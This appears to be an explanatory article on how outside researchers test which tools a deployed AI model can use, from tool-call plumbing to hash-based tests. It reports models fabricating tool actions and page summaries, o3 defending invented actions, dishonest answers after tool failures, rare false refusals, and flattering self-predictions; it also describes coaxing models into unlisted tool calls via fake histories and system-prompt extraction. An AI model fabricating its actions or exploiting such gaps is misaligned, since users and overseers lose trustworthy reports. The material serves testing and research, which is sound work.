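# How outside researchers can test which tools a deployed AI model can use

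## What tool access is and what an outsider can observe

Tool access is what a deployed AI model can read, run or change beyond writing text. A language model by itself only produces text. It cannot open a web page, run a program or look up what a user told it last week. Companies add these abilities to their products by connecting the model to other software, such as a search engine, a code interpreter or the user's email account. Each connection is a tool. The same model may have a dozen tools in one product and none in another.

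People outside the company usually learn which tools a model can use by reading the provider's documentation or asking the model. Either source can be wrong. Researchers can also give the product a task, then check its answer and any activity on servers they control. To judge what such a test proves, they need to know what happens between the question and the answer.

### The path of one request

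Suppose a user pastes a web address into a chatbot and types "summarise this page". The message goes first to the serving software, the provider's programs that supply the model's instructions, run its tool calls and return the results. This software places a system prompt before the user's message. The system prompt contains the provider's instructions and often a list of tools that gives each tool's name, purpose and inputs. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling*, the tool definitions go into the model's input in a syntax the model learned in training, and they use up space there like any other text.

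The model may then write a summary straight away or produce a tool call, a structured request that other software carries out. Here the call might consist of a tool name, such as `read_page`, and the address that the user pasted. Nothing has happened on the web yet. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that the model never runs anything itself, and that either a developer's code or Anthropic's servers carry out the request.

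Next the serving software reads the call and runs the tool. The tool may request the page from the original website while the model is answering (a live fetch), or it may use a copy that the provider or a search engine stored earlier (a cached copy). The software adds the page's text to the conversation, then sends the tool definitions, the user's message, the call and its result back to the model. The model writes its summary or issues another call, and the loop continues until there is a final answer.

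An ordinary user sees only the request and the final answer, and the model may not have called a tool in between. A model can write a plausible summary of a web page from the words in its address, without calling any tool, and the result may look much like a summary based on the page's text.

### Four things that "access" can mean

Saying that a chatbot "has web access" can mean that the model's input lists a web tool, that the serving software will run one, that the model chooses to use one in a given conversation, or that the tool can reach the web. Often all four are true, but not always.

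The list of tools in the model's input at the start of a conversation may omit some that the model can use, because OpenAI lets developers hold back rarely used tools, which the model can search for and load later. The list may also include tools that the model cannot use. A developer can send the full list but allow calls to only some of the tools on it, or can set the tool choice to "none", which has the same effect as sending no tools.

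Software that runs tools missing from the list is more worrying. Czapla (2026), a programmer, found a case by accident and described it in *The unauthorized tool call problem*, a post on the site of the AI company Answer.AI. He was using solveit, a coding environment where users decide which Python functions the model may call. Claude 4.5 called a function named `add_msg`, which he had not given it, and made up the parameters. He expected an error, but a new note appeared in his document, and the model reported that it had added the message.

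The cause was a mismatch between the list of tool descriptions sent to the model and the collection of functions in which the software looked up the name the model returned. If the collection includes functions that are not on the list, and no code compares the two, the software will run any function in the collection that the model names.

Czapla rebuilt the situation with Claude Opus 4.6. He listed one tool, `read_url`, and left a second function, `read_secret`, in the collection without listing it. The system prompt stated that tools imported by the user become available to the model. His message contained a line of import code and the words "You can use read_secret". When he asked the model to run `read_secret`, it issued the call and the function ran. In another demonstration, he gave the model only a tool for listing GitHub issues. The model called a different GitHub function, `get_me`,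 and replied with his email address.

For both demonstrations, Czapla first switched off a check that Answer.AI's libraries now contain. They therefore show what happens when a developer forgets the check, but don't measure how many products lack it. The behaviour was also inconsistent. Czapla found that models nearly always decline such requests, and that adding one exclamation mark after `read_secret` made Opus 4.6 decline. When he kept the exclamation mark but changed the name of the imported library, the call went through again. Claude Haiku 4.5 made the call about half the time. Gemini and Grok models attempted an unlisted call after he supplied a fake conversation history in which the same call had already worked. GPT-5.2 instead called `read_url` with an empty or irrelevant address, because OpenAI constrains the model's output to valid calls of listed tools.

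Opus 4.6 refused, replying that `read_url` was its only tool. That matched the list of tools in its input, but the software would have run `read_secret` if the model had requested it. A self-report, meaning a model's statements about its own tools or actions, can draw on that list but not on the code that handles the model's calls. Czapla proposes that this code, or preferably the provider's, compare the name in each call with the list and blank out any name that is not on it.

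A model may not use a tool it has access to. By default, in OpenAI's interface, the model determines how many tools to call, if any. A working tool can go unused for a whole conversation, which is one reason why a null result, a test that finds no sign of a tool, is weak evidence that the tool does not exist.

Finally, tools differ in what they can reach, so knowing that a model can run code leaves out most of what a security researcher would want to know. A code interpreter may or may not have an internet connection. A page reader may open any site or only those on an approved list; Anthropic's *Server tools* describes domain filtering for the tools that Anthropic runs. A GitHub tool can access only what the user's account can access.

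### Affordances in AI auditing

Much of the literature on AI auditing discusses tool access as "affordances". Apollo Research's *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, 2023), the usual reference, defines a system's available affordances as its "environmental resources and opportunities for affecting the world". Its standard example is internet access. The paper distinguishes affordances from absolute capabilities, which are the behaviours a system could show given any possible set of affordances. A model that has learned to browse the web but has no internet connection has the absolute capability to browse, but lacks the contextual capability, which covers only what the model can do right now.

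Sharkey and colleagues use the term "reachable capabilities" for what a system could do by using its present affordances to obtain further ones. In their example, GPT-4 may fail to add two six-digit numbers by itself, but with a web browser it can get the sum from an online calculator. A list of tools therefore understates what a model can do, since a model with a browser can also use any service the browser can open. They conclude that any proposal to change a system's affordances should go through an audit, even if the model itself stays the same.

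Later authors have sometimes changed the meaning of "affordances". *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) keeps the 2023 definition and treats permissions separately, as a way to limit what a system can do with an affordance it needs for its task. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025) uses "affordances" for the components and design of an agentic system, and counts executing code as a capability. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists "capabilities to use tools" among the model's capabilities and "access to tools" under affordances and other sources of risk. The distinction between access and capability is useful in testing because a chatbot that fails to read a page may lack the tool or may use it badly.

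"Affordance" is also a broader term than "tool access", and broader than this subject requires. Sharkey and colleagues use it to include the number of people a system interacts with and the guardrails on its output.

### What a chat user, an API customer and a website owner can see

Chat users can observe the least. They see their message, the answer, and any notices or source links the product displays. With some technical skill, they can also time the answers and inspect the data the product sends to the browser. The system prompt, the tool list and the code that handles tool calls stay on the provider's side.

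An API customer is a developer whose program sends requests to the model through the provider's application programming interface (API). The customer can write the system prompt and supply the tool list, and receives the name and arguments of each call to those tools. What else the customer can see depends on where the tool runs. What Anthropic calls client tools run in the customer's own application, so the customer has a complete record of them. Server tools, such as web search, run on Anthropic's machines, and the customer sees the call and its result. Anthropic's *Web search tool* shows a response that contains the address and title of a source, the passage the model cited and the number of searches, with some of the data encrypted.

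A developer using the API can see tool access much more clearly than a chat user can, but only for the API. A company's chatbot and its API may run the same model with different instructions and tools. Under the EU code's definition of a model, versions of one model may differ in the tools they have. A developer who finds no code interpreter in the API therefore can't be certain whether the chatbot has one.

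A website owner can get evidence from outside the conversation, which a chatbot cannot invent. The web server can log each request, recording the time, the page, the sender's network address and the user agent, which is the name a program gives for itself when it requests a page. That name can be false. The log does not contain the user's question or the model's answer, and it will have no new entry if the chatbot works from a cached copy.

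Several of the most useful tests require the tester to be both the chat user and the owner of a website. The tester sets up a canary URL, a web address made for one test and published nowhere else, and asks the chatbot to read it. If the server log then shows a request for that address, the request very probably came from that conversation. The page can also contain a canary token, which is random text planted in a page or file so that its reappearance shows where content came from. These are black-box tests, meaning they use only what an ordinary user or website owner can send and observe.

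### What users believe about their tools

Users often guess wrong about tool access. The best evidence is *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues, 2026), a study of real conversations with a free chatbot that ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024. The chatbot's configuration is public, and it had no tools: no web access, no code interpreter, no file uploads and no memory of earlier sessions. It therefore could not fulfill any request that depended on one of these.

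The researchers took 11,429 English-language conversations that contained Python code and used language models to pick out likely cases. After removing duplicates and conversations partly in other languages, they had 754, each read by at least one researcher. They found that 450 of these contained a prompt that fitted at least one of eight misconceptions, and a few conversations fitted more than one.

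| What the prompt assumed | Conversations |
|---|---|
| The chatbot can read web pages or other online resources | 221 |
| It can calculate like a calculator or algebra program | 85 |
| It can execute code | 84 |
| It can produce images, audio or other non-text output | 62 |
| It remembers earlier sessions | 8 |
| It can act on the user's own computer | 7 |
| It knows of software released after its training | 6 |
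| It obeys a command to clear the session | 5 |

The chatbot did little to correct these beliefs. Only 138 of the 450 conversations (30.7%) contained an explicit statement that it could not do something. The share was 62.9% where users wanted images or other non-text output and 25.3% where they wanted it to read something online. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a text-only system can fake having read a page much more easily than it can fake a picture. In one conversation, the chatbot listed "key points from the linked website" that described a different method from the one on the page. In another, it confirmed that it had set a reminder to call someone in two days.

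The mistake about web access also recurred. Of the 144 network addresses it came from, 26 had it in more than one conversation. Nobody repeated the mistake about images. Perhaps users learn from a visible failure but not from an invented summary, though the researchers point out that disappointed users may have left.

These figures are not rates for chatbot users in general. The screening will have missed cases, and the researchers inferred beliefs from prompts, some of which may have come from people who were only testing the chatbot. The chatbot is also old. Web search and code execution have since become common features, but a user who asks for a page summary today may still be wrong to expect a live fetch, depending on the product and the subscription. OpenAI's Python interpreter for GPT-4, for example, began in 2023 as an option for paying subscribers and only later became a default.

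O'Brien and colleagues conclude that users need to get this information outside the conversation. They propose icons or a standard "specs sheet" in the interface, and they suspect that marking the features a product lacks would help more than marking those it has. A tool-access specification would be a fuller document of this kind, in which the provider publishes which tools a product has, under which conditions and with what limits.

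## Asking the model which tools it has

The quickest way to find out which tools a chatbot has is to ask it. The answer may well be right, because the model's input often contains a list of its tools. But the answer is not based on the code that runs the tools, so the model may claim a tool that the product lacks or deny one that it has.

### Where the answer comes from

If a model answers by repeating its system prompt, the answer is only as accurate as the prompt. The prompt may not match what the software will run, as in Czapla's demonstrations.

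If the prompt does not list the model's tools, or the question goes beyond that list, the model has to guess from its training data. That data includes a lot of writing about AI assistants, much of it older than the product and some of it about competitors. A model trained on many statements that chatbots cannot browse may say that it cannot browse, even in a product where it can. O'Brien and colleagues mention an analysis of conversations with Google's Bard that found the opposite error. When users asked about its capabilities, the chatbot sometimes described abilities it did not have.

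The system prompt may also tell the model to keep its configuration secret. In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave four models known system prompts and scored how closely each model's description matched the original, with 1 as a perfect match. The average score was 0.719 with no secrecy instruction, 0.676 with one sentence asking the model not to share its configuration, and 0.587 with a long passage warning of ways people might ask. The models still gave descriptions under these instructions, but less accurate ones. A user who gets a vague list of tools therefore can't tell whether the model is following a secrecy instruction or has nothing more to report.

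Lastly, the model may make up tools or tool use. The best-known false self-reports are of this kind. In most of them, the model implied that it had used a tool when nobody had asked about its tools.

### Invented pages

ChatGPT had no web access in March 2023, but it would "summarise" a page when given its address, so many users concluded that it could read the web. Willison (2023), in *ChatGPT couldn’t access the internet*, tested this with four made-up addresses on the news site Ars Technica. The first was worded like the address of an article revealing that Taylor Swift is secretly a panda, and the second like that of an article about her discovering a new breed of panda. The other two were worded like addresses of articles about her arguing for science education, one dated March 2023 and the other March 2021.

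ChatGPT refused to summarize the panda articles, calling them fictitious. It also refused to summarize the 2023 article on science education, saying that March 2023 was still in the future. For the 2021 address, it produced a convincing summary that included a tweet by Swift marking a science teachers' conference.

The refusals were more misleading than the summary, because a chatbot that rejects absurd addresses and accepts a plausible one appears to have looked them up. Willison, a programmer who had used ChatGPT since its launch, admits that the first two refusals made him wonder whether OpenAI had added web access. But ChatGPT could have produced all four replies from the words and dates in the addresses alone. When he pasted a link to a Google document that anyone with the link could open, ChatGPT correctly replied that it could not access the document, but it also asked for a "publicly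 accessible link", which wrongly implied that it could open public links.

GPT-4, then in preview, was no more reliable. In one conversation it replied that it could not access live websites. In another it summarised the non-existent 2021 article, this time describing it as an opinion piece by Swift herself. Willison could not find a pattern in when it refused and when it invented a summary, so a tester who asked only once would have got one firm answer or the other by chance.

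Willison suggests a check that still works. The tester takes an address that the chatbot seems to have read, changes some words in it, confirms that the new address leads nowhere, and asks for a summary. If the chatbot summarises the missing page, this shows that it will invent content when it has none, but does not prove that it has no web tool. By August 2024, when Willison added a note that ChatGPT had long since gained the ability to browse, there was already a case of a browsing product inventing a page.

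In May 2024 Nilay Patel, editor of the technology site The Verge, pasted the address of one of his own articles into ChatGPT and asked for a summary. The model, GPT-4o, made one up. Willison (2024) explains in *Nilay Patel reports a hallucinated ChatGPT summary of his own article* that The Verge had blocked ChatGPT's browsing tool in its robots.txt, the file in which a website states which pages automated visitors may request. If Patel had asked ChatGPT whether it had web access, it would have truthfully said yes. That answer would not have helped him, because the tool could not open his article and the model did not tell him so.

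### Invented actions

Models also claim to have taken actions they never took. In 2025 Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, reported on a pre-release version of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. O'Brien and colleagues quote the report's conclusion that o3 "frequently fabricates actions it took to fulfill user requests", and defended the fabrications at length when users challenged it. Follow-up questions were therefore a poor way to check a claim, because o3 could respond by elaborately justifying something that had never happened.

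Some false claims come from the serving software as much as from the model. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) traces one such mechanism. It also examined runs by 13 models, looking only at runs that had gone wrong in substance, and found that the share involving fabricated tool use ranged from 0% for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B to 42.5% for Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B.

In 469 of these runs, a proprietary model made no tool call. In 462 of them, the model had written both a tool request and a final answer in the same piece of text. The software checked for a final answer first and ended the run before the tool could start, so the user received the result the model had predicted the tool would return. The same model may behave differently with a different interface. Qwen2.5-14B issued tool calls in 61% of runs with this software and in 93.5% when it used its built-in format for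 tool calls. An outsider who catches a chatbot in a false claim has therefore learned something about that product, and should be cautious about assuming that the same model would behave the same way elsewhere.

### What newer models do

Current models are more honest about their tools than older ones, at least by their developers' measurements, but they still make false claims. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two tests. The first uses coding tasks chosen to elicit misrepresentations of the model's work, including false claims about completed actions and tool access. At the highest reasoning setting, the older GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. The second test gives the model a task that would normally need a web search, but makes the search tool unavailable, and measures how often the final message leaves this out. GPT-5.6 Sol left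 it out ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI ran both tests without the developer prompt that its own products include to discourage such behaviour, and it does not expect the coding rates to match those in real use. The results are useful for comparing the two models, but a ChatGPT user can't use them to judge how far to trust a particular answer.

A broken tool is a harder case than a missing one, because the model's input still lists the broken tool. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,024 such cases. Each was a question about a value that only a tool could supply, such as the balance of a fictional bank account. The software forced the model to call the tool, which always returned something unusable. Most of the tests used Gemini 2.5 Flash. The main analysis covers the 688 questions that the tool should have been able to answer, according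 to its description.

The model gave a dishonest answer in 14.1% of these cases. The rate depended almost entirely on how the tool failed. It was 0% when the tool returned an error status, and 45.3% when the tool returned a status of "ok" but had replaced the value with the word "REDACTED". The paper defines dishonesty broadly. It includes passing on a garbled value as if it were the answer, which looks more like carelessness than deceit. But the difference between the two rates is too large for the definition to explain. Chat users never see the status, so they can't tell which of the two situations a given answer came from.

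Sethi and colleagues also looked for the opposite error, which they call an unfaithful refusal. The account tool fails, and the model replies, "I am not able to access account balances." That is false, because the tool is for reading balances. Such refusals were rare. Under the main prompt, the published rates work out to one false refusal and 96 fabricated or garbled values. Under a neutral prompt, which didn't say how to treat the tool's output, there were 12 false refusals and 58 such values. At least for this model, false claims were much more common than false denials, but a tester who takes "I can't do that" as proof that a tool is missing will sometimes be wrong.

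They also found that requiring the model to state, before answering, whether the retrieval had worked cut the dishonest share from 14.1% to 0.87%. They examined the prompts of nine agent frameworks, and none included instructions for what the model should do when a tool fails.

*Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) removed tools that a task required and found that agents frequently continued anyway and sometimes produced correct output. The researchers read 100 of these cases by hand and found that in 91 of them the agent had answered without using any of the required tools. They suspect that the models remembered the answers, since the tasks came from public datasets. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence for a model's claim that it used a tool, unless the task cannot be solved from memory.

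Error rates also depend on what counts as an error. In one test in *The Reasoning Trap* (2025), the user asks for a tool that does not exist. The model fails if it states that the tool exists, tries to call it, builds a replacement or answers the question directly. The last rule is strict, because a model that answers from memory without mentioning a tool has made no false statement about its access. A model passes if it shows how the user could call such a tool if they had one. According to the paper's subtitle, stronger reasoning increases tool hallucination, which seems to conflict with OpenAI's improved results for GPT-6 Astra. The paper and OpenAI used different tests and models, and training against false reports may matter more than reasoning ability.

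### Asking a model what it would do

Testers often want to know how a model will use its tools, as well as which ones it has. For example, they may want to know whether a chatbot will search the web before answering a question about the news, or ask before sending an email. Testers can't learn this from a tool list, and the model's own predictions about what it will do are nearly useless.

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, measured how often models behave in certain ways and then asked the same models to predict the results. In one of the nine evaluations, they recorded how often a model abandons a correct exam answer when the user objects, for each exam subject. They then checked whether the model predicted higher rates for the subjects where it gave in more often. They measured this with the correlation r, which is 1 when predictions rise and fall exactly with the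 behaviour and 0 when there is no linear relation. They tested twelve model configurations from six companies, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with and without reasoning.

When models had only a description of the situation, the average correlation between their predictions about themselves and their measured behaviour was 0.04. Llama-3.3-70B predicted for every exam subject that it would never give in. Showing the models the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24, but asking them the same question about "capable AI agents in general" worked as well, at 0.28. A model's behaviour correlated more strongly with other models' predictions about themselves (0.35), and most strongly with the average of the other models' measured behaviour (0.53), which requires no predictions. The largest models were not detectably better than the small ones at predicting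 their own behaviour.

The one consistent effect of asking a model about itself was a more flattering answer. For behaviours where a high rate is harmful, models put their own rate 15 percentage points lower than the rate they gave for AI agents in general.

These results concern predictions of behaviour, so the figure of 0.04 should not be applied to questions about tools. A model that reads its tool list has a record to answer from. Blandfort and Pawar found that a model's predictions improved when it saw its own past results, but a different model that saw the same results predicted better still. The useful information was therefore in the record, and the model had no special insight to add. The same is probably true of tools. A model can give a good answer to "Do you have a search tool?" if the list is in its input, but when asked "When do you use it?" it will mostly describe what AI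 assistants usually do.

### Does a repeated answer count for more?

As a precaution, researchers can ask the model several times, in new conversations and in different words, and trust what stays the same. In *Just Ask*, the largest test of this idea so far, Zheng and colleagues used an automated agent to question 41 commercial models about their system prompts, through a service that passes requests on to many companies. The same reasoning would apply to tool lists, since they are often part of the system prompt.

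For most of the 41 the researchers had no real prompt to compare the answers with, so they measured how well the answers agreed with each other. They turned each answer into an embedding, a list of 3,072 numbers that represents its meaning. The similarity of answers A and B is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings:

similarity(A, B) = (e_A · e_B) / (‖e_A‖ ‖e_B‖)

Self-consistency is how similar the answers are when the same approach is repeated, and cross-consistency is how similar they are across different approaches. The consistency score is the average of the two. A score of at least 0.7 counted as a successful recovery of the prompt, on the reasoning that matching answers are probably real content rather than hallucination.

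All 41 models passed, so the threshold did not separate successes from failures. Stricter thresholds would have done so, with 37 models passing at 0.75, 30 at 0.80 and 19 at 0.85, but these figures don't show that the excluded models were the ones that gave false answers.

Eleven of the 41 models named the wrong company as their developer, and all eleven passed. Step3, made by the Chinese company StepFun, scored 0.770 even though it named three different developers (StepFun, DeepSeek and OpenAI) depending on how the agent asked. Arcee's Trinity Mini, another of the eleven, scored 0.876, higher than OpenAI's GPT-5.2-codex at 0.828. Zheng and colleagues attribute the wrong names to training data that contained other companies' model outputs. Six of the eleven never gave the right name in any attempt, so repeating the question would have reinforced the error.

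Such errors have little effect on the score because it compares whole texts. Two long descriptions of a helpful and honest assistant are close in meaning even if one credits OpenAI and the other DeepSeek. Likewise, two prompts that differ only in whether they list a code interpreter should score as nearly identical, even though that line is the only one that matters to someone testing tool access.

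An example in the paper's appendix shows that generic answers can count as a successful extraction. Two answers both describe an assistant made by "Company Y" that is helpful, harmless and honest and declines illegal requests. Almost any assistant could have written either one. Their similarity is 0.891, above the example's threshold of 0.6, so the paper treats them as a successful extraction "with high confidence". The paper classes 68% of the real results as "weak semantic", meaning a basic identity and generic guidelines. Only Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, supplied text that the researchers judged to be verbatim.

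The scores are open to question. The paper describes a single attempt with MiniMax M2.1 and states that no further validation was needed. Yet the results table gives the model both a self-consistency and a cross-consistency score, which require more than one answer to compare.

### Comparisons with real prompts

The paper's better evidence comes from two cases with a known prompt, in which the models were describing their actual instructions. xAI has published Grok's system prompt. The recovered version had a similarity of 0.89 to it and included product details that a generic description would not contain. For one component of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, the recovered text had a similarity of 0.94 to a prompt that others had taken from the program's files.

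The results for five production assistants were more mixed.

| Assistant | Similarity to the reference prompt |
|---|---|
| Gemini CLI | 0.872 |
| Perplexity Sonar | 0.680 |
| Codex CLI | 0.671 |
| Copilot CLI | 0.669 |
| Cursor Agent CLI | 0.621 |

Gemini CLI and Codex CLI are open-source, so their true prompts are available. The other three are closed, and the paper does not explain where their reference prompts came from. A similarity of 0.67 means that the two texts cover similar subjects, not that 67% of the text is right, so a tool could easily be missing or invented.

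Zheng and colleagues report a correlation of 0.94 between consistency and similarity to the real prompt, and conclude that high consistency reliably indicates an accurate result. (This 0.94 is unrelated to the similarity score for Claude Code.) If this relationship held in general, an outsider could estimate accuracy by measuring consistency.

The correlation appears over the course of a conversation, as the answers become more consistent and closer to the true prompt. Two measures that both change as the model writes more about itself can correlate strongly even if neither is a good guide to the other at a given moment or across different products.

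The choice of "true" prompts is a more serious problem. According to the paper's appendix, the researchers built the prompts for the controlled tests from the same models' self-descriptions in the earlier round of questioning. A model that ignored its system prompt and gave its usual self-description would therefore still produce something similar to the prompt. High similarity in this test can't distinguish a model that reads its instructions from one that repeats a habitual answer. Prompts with arbitrary content, such as a tool with a nonsense name, would have avoided this.

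Zheng and colleagues concede in their limitations section that, where no public prompt exists, the consistency score "measures agreement across attempts rather than accuracy". This is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim of 100% success, which rests on that score.

### If there is no hidden prompt

Some of the 41 models may have had no system prompt. The researchers reached them through an API, where the customer normally writes the system prompt, and 23 of the models have open weights that any company can run without added instructions. If a model without a system prompt describes its "core instructions", it is describing habits it acquired in training.

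Those habits can be very stable, but consistent answers are not necessarily accurate. Blandfort and Pawar found that models' reports about themselves hardly changed when the question was repeated, and agreed across models, but still failed to predict what the models did. This suggests another explanation for Zheng and colleagues' finding that 96% of the recovered prompts mention avoiding harm and 91% mention helpfulness. They infer that the industry has converged on the same principles in its system prompts, but models that had learned to describe themselves in similar terms would produce the same figures even without system prompts.

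Bayes' rule shows what is missing. How far a consistent answer should raise a tester's belief in a hidden prompt depends on a ratio:

P(consistent answer | prompt exists) / P(consistent answer | no prompt)

Suppose, for illustration, that 95% of models with a hidden prompt give consistent answers, and that 90% of models without one do too. The ratio is then about 1.06, so consistent answers would move a tester who began at even odds to a probability of only 51%. If only 10% of models without a prompt gave consistent answers, the same result would raise the probability to about 90%. The paper contains no estimate of how often models without a prompt give consistent answers. A tester could easily get one by running an open-weight model with an empty system prompt, asking it the same questions and calculating the score. If the score is above 0.7, passing that threshold is no evidence of a prompt.

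When a tester repeatedly asks a model which tools it has, conflicting answers are more informative than consistent ones. If a chatbot lists a code interpreter in one conversation and denies having one in the next, either one answer is false or the product changed in between, perhaps because the provider was testing a new feature on some users. In both cases, the tester learns not to rely on a single answer.

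Unusual details are better evidence than general statements. Any model can guess that it has "web search", but an exact tool name with unusual input fields is harder to guess. If the model repeats these word for word in separate conversations, it is probably reading them from its input. It could still have learned the name from published documentation, so the tester should check there first. As a control, similar to Willison's addresses, the tester can also ask about an invented tool with a plausible name. If the chatbot claims to have that tool too, its other claims deserve little trust.

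Even a correct list of tools does not show that each tool works. An API customer can compare what the model says it did with the record of its tool calls, but a chat user needs a task whose result the model could not have produced without the tool, such as computing the hash of a long random text.

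## Tasks that only a working tool can complete

A chatbot can falsely claim to have a tool, but without that tool it can't complete a well-chosen task that requires it. The answer to such a task must be one the model can't guess or recall from training. The tester must be able to check the answer, preferably against one worked out in advance. The model must also have no other way to reach the answer, such as long reasoning or text already in its input.

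Natural-looking tests often break one of these conditions. When Meta put its model Muse Spark on its chat site in April 2026, the chatbot listed 16 tools on request. Willison (2026), in *Meta’s new model is Muse Spark*, describes trying several of them. He told the chatbot to run code to confirm its versions of Python and SQLite, a database program, and it answered 3.9.25 and 3.34.1. This answer is weak evidence that it had run the code, because the tool description it had just recited mentioned Python 3.9, SQLite's version numbers are public, and Willison had nothing to compare the answer with.

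In another, more convincing test, the chatbot generated a picture of a raccoon, and he told it to analyse the picture with OpenCV, an image-processing library. It returned a chart with the picture's dimensions and its five most common colours, giving each colour's percentage to one decimal place. A model that can see the picture might name the colours without using OpenCV, but it would struggle to guess the percentages. Anyone who downloads the picture can try to reproduce them, though the results may not match exactly because the chatbot did not show the code it ran.

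### Hashing a random string

Asking for a hash is a cleaner test of code execution. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns any text into a short string, in this case 64 hexadecimal digits (0 to 9 and a to f). Changing one character of the text changes the whole string, and the only known way to get the string is to do the calculation.

The tester generates a random string of, say, 32 characters on their own computer and records its SHA-256 hash. In a new conversation, they paste in the string, ask the chatbot to compute the hash by running code, and compare its answer with the recorded hash. The string has to be new because a model may have memorized the hash of a common one. The hash of "hello", for example, begins 2cf24dba and appears on many web pages.

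Each hexadecimal digit has 16 possible values, so the chance of guessing the first eight is 1 in 16^8, or about one in 4.3 billion. Over a thousand attempts, the chance of even one correct guess is about one in 4.3 million. Checking eight digits is therefore enough to rule out luck, though comparing all 64 helps when the answer is wrong.

A wrong hash does not prove that the tool is missing. Some commands add an invisible line break to the text before hashing it, so the tester should also compare the answer with the hash of the text plus a line break. If the answer differs from the correct hash in only a few digits, the model probably ran the code and miscopied the result, since two unrelated hashes agree in only about four of their 64 digits.

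A correct hash shows that some part of the product ran a computation, but it doesn't show what else the tool can do. Willison (2026), in *ChatGPT Containers can now run bash, pip/npm install packages, and download files*, explored what else ChatGPT's code environment could do in January 2026, after noticing a tool name that he could not find in OpenAI's documentation. He had ChatGPT run "hello world" programs in nine languages, including Ruby, Swift and C++. A model can predict what a "hello world" program prints without running it, so Willison relied on ChatGPT's Activity panel, which displays the commands and their output and which he believes the model cannot fake. A correct hash would not have shown which language ran either, because the hash of a string is the same in Swift as in Python.

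Willison suspected that he was seeing a preview, so he tried some of the new features again in a free account, where they also worked. He also found that the environment could not make ordinary network requests but could install software packages through an OpenAI proxy. A tester who had only tried to open a website might have concluded that the environment had no network access at all.

The answer also depends on which part of the product the tester opens. ChatGPT Work, which OpenAI announced in July 2026, has its own tab beside the Chat tab. Willison (2026) reports in *Understanding ChatGPT Work* that its cloud version can run code with internet access and keep files between sessions, and that Chat can do neither. When he wrote in August, only subscribers paying at least $20 a month could use it. The desktop app can also run Work tasks locally. The agent then works directly on the user's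 machine, according to Latent Space's *Unpacking ChatGPT Work*, so a correct hash from a local task may have been computed on the tester's own computer.

### How much models can compute unaided

Reasoning models can do long calculations by writing out the steps, so a task that once required a tool may no longer require one. *LLM Mental Math* (GitHub user sanand0, 2025) tested dozens of models on seven multiplications, five times each. In May 2025, no model solved the hardest, 987,654,321 × 123,456,789. In a June 2026 update, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got every multiplication right.

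A marking error may explain part of that change. In the first run, JavaScript had rounded the expected 18-digit product, so a correct answer could have been marked wrong. The numbers were also a poor choice, because a model may have memorised the product of such a well-known pair.

Other estimates of what models can multiply vary widely. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that frontier models cannot do five-digit multiplication when they have to answer without written reasoning. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), frontier models stayed above 50% accuracy up to eight digits, and every model failed at 15 digits.

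*Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) provides the most relevant evidence for testing a code interpreter. The researchers disabled all tools and asked models what each of 371 Python and C++ programs would print for a given input. Each program had one input that led to a short run and another that led to a longer one.

| Model | Reasoning | Correct, short runs | Correct, longer runs |
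|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | high | 93.0% | 77.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | minimal | 46.2% | 32.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | high | 91.5% | 71.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | off | 19.2% | 14.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | high | 82.0% | 44.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | off | 12.2% | 13.0% |

If a chatbot correctly predicts what a short program prints, that is almost no evidence that it ran the program. One of the longer runs looped 1,002 times over an input that repeated "01" 501 times. A model may find a pattern in such a regular input and skip most of the work, which is another reason to use random text.

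Even hashes are not a completely reliable test for a working tool. MD5, an older hash function, processes a short text in 64 rounds, and each round depends on the one before. Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, split this into 196 steps and had gpt-oss-120b, a fairly small open-weight model, work through them in order. In the basic version, ordinary code did the arithmetic for each step, while the model chose the steps and carried four large numbers from one to the next. With one hosting provider, the model got the hash right in 21 of the 34 runs that produced one. Another 71 runs produced no hash, though some of these were development runs that the researchers aborted.

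Pai and Xian then replaced the arithmetic code with more copies of the same model, which computed each step three times and took a majority vote. Language models could now produce a correct hash without an exact calculator, but they still needed software to pass every step back and forth. A chatbot without tools would have to do all the steps in one long stretch of reasoning, so it is unlikely to produce a correct hash today. Testers should not assume that this will remain true.

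### Setting the difficulty

The simplest remedy is to lengthen the calculation without lengthening the question. The tester can ask the chatbot to hash a random string, hash the result, and repeat this 1,000 times. A code interpreter does this in a fraction of a second.

If a model gets each step right with probability p, and one mistake ruins the result, its chance of completing n steps is

P(success) = p^n

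Suppose a model makes one mistake in every 10,000 steps. With 196 steps per hash, it would get a single hash right about 98% of the time. A chain of 1,000 hashes takes 196,000 steps, and its chance falls to about three in a billion. (SHA-256 also has 64 rounds, with more work in each, so the MD5 count is a low estimate.)

The formula assumes that the error rate is constant and that models never correct their mistakes, but neither is quite true. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) found in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that models answering without reasoning made more errors as a task went on, partly because they were reading their earlier ones. It is safer to measure the difficulty at which a model without tools fails than to calculate it.

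Sinha and colleagues show how to do this efficiently. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, named some of the words, and asked for the sum of their numbers. They then used a binary search to find the longest sum each model could do with at least 80% accuracy, trying longer sums when the model succeeded and shorter ones when it failed. The limit was 2,176 steps for GPT-5, 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Large models that had to answer directly, such as DeepSeek V3, could do no more than six steps.

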